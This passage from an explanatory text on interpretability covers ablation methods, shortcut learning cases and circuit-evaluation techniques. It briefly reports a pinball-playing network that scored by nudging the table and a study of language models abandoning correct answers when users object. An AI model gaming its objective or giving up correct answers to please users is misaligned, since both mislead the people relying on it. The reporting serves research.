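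Selectivity also depends on how many neurons are ablated. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.05% of neurons in the same model, accuracy fell by 15.0% within a domain and by about 1.2% outside it. When they ablated the top 5%, it fell by 43.0% and 16.6%. The most important neurons are therefore the most selective, and the sets become less specific to their domains as they grow.

#### What the neurons have in common

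Han and colleagues also measured how many important neurons two tasks share, as a percentage of all the neurons in either set. The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that each shares about 23% of its neurons with the other. Calling a domain's important neurons a "module" may therefore suggest that they are more unified than they are.

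Two controls make it less likely that the grouping comes from the test materials. GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, showed only a division between language and everything else. Grouping tasks by the wording of their prompts also reproduced the four domains much less well than grouping them by shared neurons. But the wording check compared prompts, not answers. Han and colleagues scored each neuron at the last token before the answer, so a neuron that helps write a particular number could look important for many arithmetic tasks without doing any arithmetic.

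Han and colleagues' evidence is stronger than the evidence for a "Donkey Kong transistor", because they always tested neurons on a task they hadn't used to select them. Jonas and Kording expected their transistor results not to hold for a new game. Han and colleagues' results also agree with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific to a task than circuits made of heads and whole MLPs. The results support the claim that small sets of neurons selectively influence language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, but they don't show what the neurons compute. The evidence for a separate social domain is weaker.

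The evidence for the comparison with the brain is weaker, because Han and colleagues assigned each task to a domain according to which brain network they expected it to use. They note that many of these tasks have not been tested directly in people.

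## Shortcut learning

A component can affect a task selectively without doing what the task is meant to test. It may detect a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail when the cow stands on a beach. If most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, a classifier could identify cows by detecting grass. Ablating the component that detects grass would then make the classifier worse at recognising cows, and a researcher could correctly conclude that the component matters but wrongly conclude that it detects cows.

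### A classifier that uses the background

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cows and camels by adding the outputs of two components, and a positive total means "cow". The background component outputs +3 for grass and −3 for sand. The shape component outputs +1 or −1, and its sign is right for 70% of the animals, whatever the background. The background always decides the answer because 3 outweighs 1.

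In the researcher's test set, the background matches the animal in 95% of the photographs (cows on grass, camels on sand). The classifier labels all of those photographs correctly and no others, so its accuracy is 95%. If the researcher sets the background component to zero, the shape component determines the label and accuracy falls to 70%. The table also includes two other test sets, one in which background and animal are unrelated and one in which they usually conflict.

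| Share of photographs where background and animal agree | Intact | Background component ablated | Effect (points) | Shape component ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 70% | +25 | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | −20 | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 70% | −65 | 5% |

On the first test set, the background component seems to recognise the animals and the shape component seems to do nothing. On the second, ablating the background component improves the classifier. The usual controls would not have revealed the problem. In held-out photographs from the same collection, the background also matches the animal 95% of the time, and ablating a random component would reduce accuracy less than ablating the background component. If half of the photographs show grass, the background component's mean is zero, so mean ablation would give the same result as zero ablation.

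Splitting the test photographs into two groups does reveal the problem. Where background and animal agree, the ablation lowers accuracy from 100% to 70%, an effect of +30 points. Where they conflict, it raises accuracy from 0% to 70%, an effect of −70. If *p* is the share of photographs that agree, the overall effect in points is:

effect = 30p − 70(1 − p) = 100p − 70

The effect changes sign at p = 0.7, although the network does not change. Whether the component helps the classifier therefore depends on the test photographs as well as the network.

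### Historical cases, 1904 to 2020

The following historical cases involve a horse, a legend and classifiers much smaller than today's models. Researchers still cite them, sometimes incorrectly.

#### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, of Berlin, believed that his horse Hans could read, count and do arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he tested this by comparing questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers the questioner did not. For the addition test, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both.

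| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Find the placard with a given word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Pfungst then looked for the cue by blocking the horse's senses, starting with sight. In 102 tests with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could still see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

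An earlier attempt with small blinders had misled several observers. Hans kept straining to see over them, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether he had succeeded. Hans was right in 72% of these uncertain tests and in 24% of the 25 tests in which he certainly could not see over them. Von Osten counted both groups as tests without sight, which gave 34 right answers out of 64. Hans therefore seemed able to answer without seeing anyone, but the blinders had often failed to block his view.

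Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind, and he had tests to support this. When he blocked the horse's hearing, 19 of 20 answers were wrong, and when he left a gap for the sound, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got right answers with the hearing blocked. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking, the questioner leaned slightly forward without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right count, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by showing that Hans failed when questioners suppressed the movements, and that anyone who made them deliberately could get whatever answer they wanted.

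#### The tank detector

A famous story about a shortcut in a neural network is probably untrue. In a common version, the US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it scored perfectly on photographs it had not seen. It then failed on a new set of photographs because it had learned to recognise the weather. In the original set, the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days.

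*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the tank story dating back to 1992 and finds no original source for any of them. They are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American in some versions and Soviet in others. The 1992 version, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, puts the tanks in the sunny pictures instead of the cloudy ones.

The story probably began with a question at a conference. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested there that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on detecting tanks in aerial photographs in those years, but Kanal remembered the project as a success that the Army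 then classified. An earlier report on the project describes a processing step that removed the overall brightness of each picture.

#### The husky and the wolf

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs. They deliberately picked photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, although people often retell the case as an accident. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom.

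To test whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow, the researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. The students then saw explanations from LIME, a tool that hides parts of an input in many combinations and estimates how much each part contributed to the prediction. Afterwards, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

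The same paper also reports a shortcut that nobody planted. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones was right on 94.0% of test posts from the collection it was trained on, but on only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. It had relied on details such as author names and message headers. When the researchers removed many of these details and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts and rose to 69.0% on the websites. Anyone who chose between the two versions by their scores on the original collection would have picked the one that did worse on the websites.

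#### Answers without the question

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences. Two groups tested this by training classifiers on the hypothesis alone. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) proposes such a classifier as a baseline for any dataset of this kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier using only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis does well on two popular datasets.

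The cues came from the people whom researchers had paid to write the hypotheses. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis written to follow from it, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out who the people are. The neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction contains the word "not". Writers reused these patterns, so a classifier can often guess the label from the style of the hypothesis.

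Suppose a network trained on such data has a neuron that detects "not". Ablating it would lower the network's accuracy mainly on contradictions, so the neuron would look like a contradiction detector. The baseline shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, so this could happen, but a network that sees both sentences might still use the premise.

#### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did much worse on scans from hospitals it had not seen. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network could identify a scan's hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff had placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

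In an invented example, hospital A has 300 pneumonia cases among 1,000 scans, and hospital B has 20 among 1,000. A network that recognises only the hospital gives every scan from A the same high score and every scan from B the same low one. If one sick and one healthy patient are drawn at random from the combined data, the sick patient comes from A 94% of the time and the healthy one 42% of the time. Counting ties as half, the network ranks the two correctly 76% of the time, though within either hospital it would do no better than chance.

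The evidence that the network used the hospital is good but indirect. The network could identify the hospital, so this information was decodable, but networks often carry information they do not use. Its poor results at other hospitals fit the explanation, but those hospitals also differ in their equipment and patients.

#### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence. It compares an older design, the Fisher vector classifier, with a deep neural network. Both scored well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For each answer, a heatmap divided the score among the photograph's pixels. For some horse pictures, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained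 a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

They then tested the cue by removing it and by adding it, as Pfungst had. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher classifier's "horse" score and hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The second test is stronger, because damage from editing the picture might explain a weaker score but would not explain the change from "car" to "horse".

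The deep network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the strips added at the edges to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes were mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, but a program that grouped similar heatmaps revealed it. Changing how the strips were filled in strongly affected the network's answers. In another experiment, a network that played a pinball video game scored very highly by nudging the table and never using the flippers.

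#### Geirhos and colleagues' synthesis

By 2020 researchers had described many such failures under different names, and Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were the same problem. Their example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three work well on new pictures made the same way, so an ordinary test set cannot distinguish them. The network learned the location rule, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes' positions changed.

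Geirhos and colleagues classify rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on new data of the same kind but fails on data that differs systematically, while the intended rule, the one people want the network to learn, works on both. Nothing in the star and moon pictures favours the intended rule over the other two rules, but the network's design can. A convolutional network, which treats every part of a picture in the same way, could not have used location.

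The seriousness of the problem is disputed. Geirhos and colleagues think that large datasets usually still contain many shortcuts. "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend" describes the problem as real but exaggerated. It cites a 2011 study in which a car detector trained on one collection of photographs scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another, a large loss but far from total failure. It also argues that current image networks would be unlikely to learn the weather instead of tanks, because developers vary the brightness of training pictures and usually start from a network trained on a very large and varied collection.

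### Shortcuts in recent models

Models trained at large scale still learn shortcuts. Many recent examples come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues in which such models scored above chance on questions about diagrams even with the diagram removed. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes keyword shortcuts, in which a model picks a likely answer from a noun, colour or shape in the question and ignores how the objects in the picture relate. For example, a model that always answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana will usually be right.

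These models may have the visual information without using it. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), they do much worse at classifying images and judging depth than their own visual encoders, the parts that turn an image into vectors. Similarly, probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, although deleting that information did no harm.

Text-only models have shortcuts too. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists several that earlier studies found in language models, including a preference for common labels and sensitivity to prompt order. Any of these could affect an ablation study. For example, if the right answer in a set of prompts is usually "B", a head that favours "B" will appear to help with whatever the questions are about.

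Vision models trained in the ordinary way still follow planted cues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested models on three datasets with such cues. One gives each class its own colour tint, one links a facial trait to hair colour, and one links types of bird to their surroundings. In heatmaps, the ordinary models often attended to the hair or the background. Models that also learned from text descriptions did better on pictures where cue and class conflict. This result is stronger evidence than the heatmaps, which alone do not show what would happen if the cue changed.

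### Removing part of the input

Several of the tests described so far work by changing the input and measuring the output. Input ablation does this by removing or covering part of the input and leaving the network unchanged. In occlusion, the researcher covers one region of a picture at a time and records how far the score falls. LIME covers many regions in different combinations. The tests with the hypothesis-only classifier and the missing diagram remove a whole part of the input at once.

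The most useful test of the cow classifier would be to cover the cow in the image. If the classifier still outputs "cow", the background is enough to produce that output. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that described a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

Input ablation also complements component ablation. Ablating a component alone shows only that the classifier depends on it. If covering the grass changes the background component's activation and covering the cow does not, the researcher learns which cue the component carries.

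#### A blank region is also a cue

Covering part of an image puts something else in its place. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. As more squares were blacked out, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, including "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". A grid with black squares looks like a crossword puzzle, so the network was treating the covering as part of the scene.

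Covering parts of an image can make unimportant regions look important. When Jain and colleagues covered the least relevant squares first, ResNet-50 still quickly changed its answers, and once a quarter of the image was covered, most of its answers were unrelated to what remained visible. Off-distribution replacements inside a network can do the same kind of damage.

The bias also makes explanations built on occlusion unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50, using eight different colours to cover parts of the image. The regions LIME marked as important agreed between colours hardly more than random choices would. They then covered the regions LIME had ranked highest and counted how often the network's answer changed. For comparison, they repeated the test with LIME's rankings for a second copy of the network and for a network of a different design, and with a random ranking.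 All four rankings changed the answers at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

Vision transformers offer a way around this bias because they split an image into squares and treat each one as a token, so a researcher can leave tokens out without replacing them. When a small vision transformer was tested this way, its prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class, and LIME's explanation of it was better than the three alternatives. Training ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out also removed much of the bias, but the retrained model is a different network from the original.

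The problem also arises with tabular data. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) ablated inputs in datasets such as credit application records and compared three replacements: the column's median, a random value from the same column, and the value furthest from the original. They also trained a copy of each model on shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing useful, and treated its score as a floor, because losing information should not make a model do worse than one that never had any.

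With the furthest values as replacements, performance on an artificial dataset fell below this floor before 15% of the columns had been replaced. With the other two replacements, it stayed above the floor. Hameed and colleagues warn that a steep fall alone does not confirm that an explanation has found the important inputs. They recommend two more controls: removing columns in random order, and adding columns of pure noise, since any real column that ranks below the noise is probably unimportant. Categories need particular care because their averages may not match any real category. If a table codes marital status as three numbers, with (1, 0, 0) for single, replacing them with their averages might give (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

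#### Removing and retraining

Another remedy is to retrain the network on the damaged inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They start with a method that ranks the pixels of each picture by importance. They replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test pictures, train new networks from scratch and measure how far accuracy falls. (This compares different trained networks, so it is not an ablation in the sense used elsewhere here.)

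The results for randomly chosen pixels show why they thought retraining was necessary. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and averaged each retrained result over five networks.

| Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed, original network | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels removed, retrained networks | 63.53% |

Removing a random 90% of the pixels lowers accuracy by 76 points if the model is not retrained. Most of that drop occurs because the damaged images are unlike the training images, since a model retrained on the remaining pixels reaches 63.53% accuracy. Hooker and colleagues also found that several popular methods for ranking pixels did no better than a random ranking.

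However, retraining can hide the original network's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a researcher blanks out the backgrounds in all the cow and camel pictures and trains a new classifier. It has to learn the animals' shapes and might reach 90% accuracy, compared with the original's 95%. This small drop makes the background look unimportant, although the original classifier relied on it completely. ROAR measures how much information about the answer remains in the data after the removal. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one whose explanation they are testing, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a cue has been removed.

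*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a ranking can improve its ROAR score while losing information about the network. Suppose each picture has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the right answer is the colour of pixel 1. If the network uses pixel 2, a faithful explanation marks pixel 2. Removing that pixel leaves pixel 1 in place, so a retrained network is always right. An explanation that marks pixel 1 regardless of which pixel the network uses reduces the retrained network to guessing. This second explanation gets the better ROAR score because accuracy falls further, even though it doesn't depend on the network at all.

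Song and colleagues found a similar effect with real pictures when they blurred the importance rankings. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing method improved it in 74. This seems to happen because smoothing makes the removed pixels clump together. On photographs of birds, removing a random 90% of pixels left a retrained network with 62% accuracy, but removing a single random block of the same size left it with 5%. When the removed pixels are scattered, the remaining ones are enough to fill the gaps, whereas a block can remove the whole bird.

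### Separating the cue from the answer

The most reliable way to expose a shortcut is to test the network on inputs where the cue no longer matches the correct answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes such a test for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Suppose that in training a red cloth was always on the table when the instruction was to pick up the cup, and a blue cloth when it was to open the drawer. The robot could then ignore the instruction and choose the task by the cloth's color. When the test swaps the cloths, a robot that follows the instruction still does the right task, while one that learned the shortcut does the other.

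The researchers also report a shortcut rate, the share of tests in which the robot tries the task that matches the cue. If a robot succeeds in 30 of 100 swapped tests, a shortcut rate of 60% would mean it was usually following the cloth, while a rate of 5% would mean it mostly failed for other reasons, perhaps because the swap confused it.

Testing only swapped pairs reverses the link between cue and answer, so the cue still predicts the answer, but in reverse. To make the cue uninformative, the researcher needs all four combinations of cue and answer in equal numbers, as in the test set where background and animal agree half the time. Ablating the component on each combination then shows what it responds to. In the cow classifier, the effect of the ablation depends on whether the background fits the animal, not on whether the animal is a cow or a camel. Leaving the conflicting cases in their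 natural proportion takes less work but measures accuracy on them less precisely. A test set of 1,000 photographs with 95% agreement has only 50 conflicting ones, and an accuracy of 70% measured on 50 photographs has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

The same design works for circuits. Drori used sentences with two boys or two girls to distinguish the correct pronoun rule from a shortcut that pruning had introduced.

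Such a test can only separate cues that the researcher has thought of. In the stars and moons example, moving the shapes around exposes a network that relies on location, but a network that counts white pixels would pass unless the researcher also changed the shapes' sizes. Researchers would not have thought to vary the strips at the edges of the aeroplane pictures before seeing them highlighted in the heatmaps.

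The new inputs can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A cow pasted onto a beach has sharp edges and the wrong lighting, which might cause errors even if the network doesn't rely on grass. The shortcut rate helps separate these causes only if there are more than two possible answers. If the only answers are cow and camel, every mistake on a conflicting picture matches the background, whatever caused it.

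Some cues are hard to separate from the answer. Researchers can erase a hospital's metal token from an X-ray, but the scanner also affects the image, and they cannot scan the same patients at every hospital. Testing at a new hospital changes the equipment, the patients and the rate of pneumonia together, so a drop in accuracy does not identify the cue responsible. Knowing the hospital is also useful, since a doctor would be right to suspect pneumonia more readily where it is common. Ablation cannot determine whether a component that detects the hospital is a shortcut, because that depends on where people intend to use the network.

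## Tests that can expose a false finding

The most direct way to test a method for false findings is to compare its answer with the truth, but nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model. Researchers often compare new circuits for the IOI task with the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that no combination of search method and metric recovers all of that circuit. The comparison can also contradict the faithfulness score. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on GPT-2 small and scored each circuit with everything outside it set to zero. One circuit scored a perfect 1.000, although none of its top heads belonged to the known circuit. Another contained two-thirds of the known circuit's heads and scored 0.217. These results don't show which circuit is wrong, because Wang and colleagues also used ablation to find theirs.

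### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can get a known truth by building a network around a chosen algorithm. Tracr, a compiler, translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that compiled networks look nothing like trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. They instead trained small transformers to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen components. Training rewarded a network for meeting three conditions:

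- It gives the right answer.
- When a component in the planted circuit receives its activation from a second input, the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give if the matching step used the second input.
- When a component outside the planted circuit receives its activation from a second input, the answer stays the same.

Suppose the algorithm checks whether a text contains more than three x's, and head 1.2 is supposed to count them. Patching head 1.2's activation from a text with five x's into a run on a text with one should change the answer to "yes". Patching any other head should leave the answer unchanged. An earlier training method did not enforce this last requirement, and components outside the circuit then affected the output.

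The collection has 86 networks, 85 for small programs and one for a simplified version of the IOI circuit. In 16 of them, Gupta and colleagues ablated one component at a time and counted how often the output changed. The table shows two of these networks.

| Share of outputs that changed | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 4, median component in the circuit | 86% | 67% | 93% |
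| Network 4, median component outside it | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Network 20, median component in the circuit | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Network 20, most influential component outside it | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Resampling a component outside the planted circuit never changed more than 9% of outputs in any of the 16 networks. Zero ablation made most of the irrelevant components in network 4 look important, and in network 20 it missed the planted circuit and flagged a component outside it. The comparison favours resample ablation, because training also used activations from other inputs. Gupta and colleagues also accept that the planted circuits may not be quite exact.

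A faithfulness test can reject the true circuit if its tolerance is too strict. Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the planted circuit of Network 3, which outputs a number. None of the network's outputs counted as correct at a tolerance of 0.05, but 84.1% did at 0.25 and 98.9% did at 0.5.

### How well the methods find the truth

Mueller and colleagues included a network with a planted IOI circuit in MIB. They scored each search method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, they measured how far faithfulness is from 100%, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

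| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small on IOI (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate of that patch (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate of mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, a more careful gradient estimate | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes, which uses no ablation | 0.71 | 0.42 |

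Patching each connection had the best score on GPT-2 small and the worst on the planted circuit, below random ranking. The low score is odd because EAP only approximates the effects that patching measures exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts for the exact method, which is slow, and that patching connections one at a time can miss what several do together. Small differences in the first column mean little, since they come from one network and even the random ranking scored 0.06 below its expected value.

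The highest score on the planted circuit is still 0.81. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which three teams entered eight new circuit-finding methods, but it gives no planted-circuit score for any of them. Several matched GPT-2 small to within 0.02 or 0.03. One of the new methods, which ablates whole paths through the network, was off by 0.02 on GPT-2 small but by 0.57 on a Qwen model, where random ranking was off by 0.72.

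A better faithfulness score does not necessarily mean a more accurate circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports results from 1,680 circuit searches across four methods, 14 tasks and 30 random seeds. Even among circuits of equal size found by the same method, some with better faithfulness scores did worse on held-out data.

Planted networks have peculiarities that may favor some methods over others. On 16 of the *InterpBench* networks, ACDC, which ablates connections one after another, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown this difference. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks are very small, perhaps because they trained the networks to perfection. The small gradients may have handicapped methods that depend on them.

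The networks are also tiny, and each performs only one task, while a language model uses the same components for many. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such easy cases will also fail on large models. The small gradients are a reason to doubt this for gradient methods. A method that succeeds on a planted network may also still fail elsewhere. In the real GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the known IOI circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Ablating the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

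### Causal scrubbing

A planted network tests a method, but a researcher also needs a way to test a particular explanation of an ordinary model. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, proposes making every replacement that the explanation says should be harmless, all at once:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram that shows which parts of the network matter, what feature each one computes and which later parts use it. The hypothesis treats everything else as irrelevant.
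2. Pick a reference input at random and start at the network's output.
3. For each part that matters, pick another random input on which the feature has the same value, and use the part's activation on that input. Scrub that activation too, by resampling whatever feeds into it.
4. Replace everything that supposedly doesn't matter with its activation on an unrelated random input.
5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and compare the average loss with the intact network's.

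Suppose the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, D computes whether at least one of them is, and C is irrelevant. Let the reference input be (5, 6, 7). A's activation may be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. B's activation may not come from that input, because 0 is not greater than 3, but it may come from (1, 9, 2). C's activation may come from any input. D then combines activations from three different inputs, and if the hypothesis is right, its output is still "yes".

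Ablating C alone would test only whether C is irrelevant. Scrubbing also tests the labels on A and B. If A really checked for numbers greater than 6, replacing 5 with 8 would change its activation in a way that matters.

Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing on a small transformer that judges whether the brackets in a sequence balance. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the sequence starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Redwood scored each version of the hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the intact network's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. Adding a detailed account of how the first two heads work gave 88%, adding one for the third head gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. More specific claims permit more swaps of activations, so they are easier to refute.

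These percentages can make a hypothesis look better than it is. A score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, while the intact network's loss was 0.0003. Since 26% of the sequences balance, predicting a 26% chance of balance every time would give a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed network therefore did worse than one that ignored its input, although a very confident network incurs a large loss for each mistake.

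The method also showed that the standard account of induction heads was incomplete. In a two-layer model, the simple version recovered only 35% of performance. This rose to 86% when the researchers let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and allowed information through some extra routes.

#### False explanations that survive

A forum post, *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs whose steps are known. One program added four digits in a fixed order. Of 24 hypotheses about the order, those equivalent to the true one had a loss of 0, and the loss generally increased with the number of wrong steps.

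Other false hypotheses passed. In one example, the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but the program outputs the first bit. The false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters, so scrubbing replaces the first bit with a random one.

| Input | Right answer | Program's output | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
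| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing raises the error on two inputs and lowers it on the other two, so the average error doesn't change and the false hypothesis scores 100%. Looking at each input separately reveals the problem. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the network does the task badly.

Causal scrubbing can't separate features that always occur together in the data. If cows and grass always appear together in the photographs, the hypotheses "this component detects cows" and "this component detects grass" allow exactly the same swaps.

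Few researchers use the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led his team to give up interpretability research within months. He thinks others avoided it partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, and he doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that the method had worked well on toy models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the existing explanation held up.

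### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them ask whether a circuit is ideal:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a given prompt. A circuit fails if the evidence shows that one of them wins more than 60% of the time.
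- **Independence:** after the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network have no statistical relation to the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant one does. To get irrelevant connections, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
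|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Of the four published circuits, the induction and docstring circuits come from tiny transformers, and the IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

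The published circuits did better when compared with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. Ablating any of the four published circuits also did more damage than ablating random connections from outside it. For the docstring circuit, this was no longer true when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model.

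The damage an ablation causes is a poor measure on its own. When the replacement values came from an altered prompt, ablating the whole model hurt performance on the IOI and greater-than tasks less than ablating only the circuit did. Zero ablation did not produce this pattern.

A pass on the three strict tests is weaker evidence than a fail. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is ideal, so with too few prompts almost any circuit will pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

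### Controls chosen in advance

A study can also guard against false findings by fixing its controls before collecting data. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that makes a language model abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In each of eight models, they took the average activation before the model switched to a wrong answer and subtracted the average before it kept the correct one, comparing only responses to the same question.

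An ablation was trusted only if the ablated direction had first passed a test. The direction had to separate the two outcomes on questions left out of its calculation, with an AUROC of at least 0.70, and do so better than directions computed from shuffled labels. Five models failed this test. As a positive control, the same code was used to find a direction separating conversations with an objection from those without one, and that direction scored 1.000 in every model. The five failures were therefore not caused by code that couldn't find any direction.

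Aamir and Bin Adil generated the intact and ablated answers with the same software. Their ablation library often continued a prompt differently from the faster software they used elsewhere, which could have looked like an effect of the ablation. They also compared only questions that the model answered correctly at first in both runs.

As a negative control, they ablated a direction that had failed the gate. To measure uncertainty, they resampled whole questions instead of individual answers, because answers to the same question tend to agree. If four answers to each question always agreed, treating them as independent would make the confidence interval half as wide as it should be.

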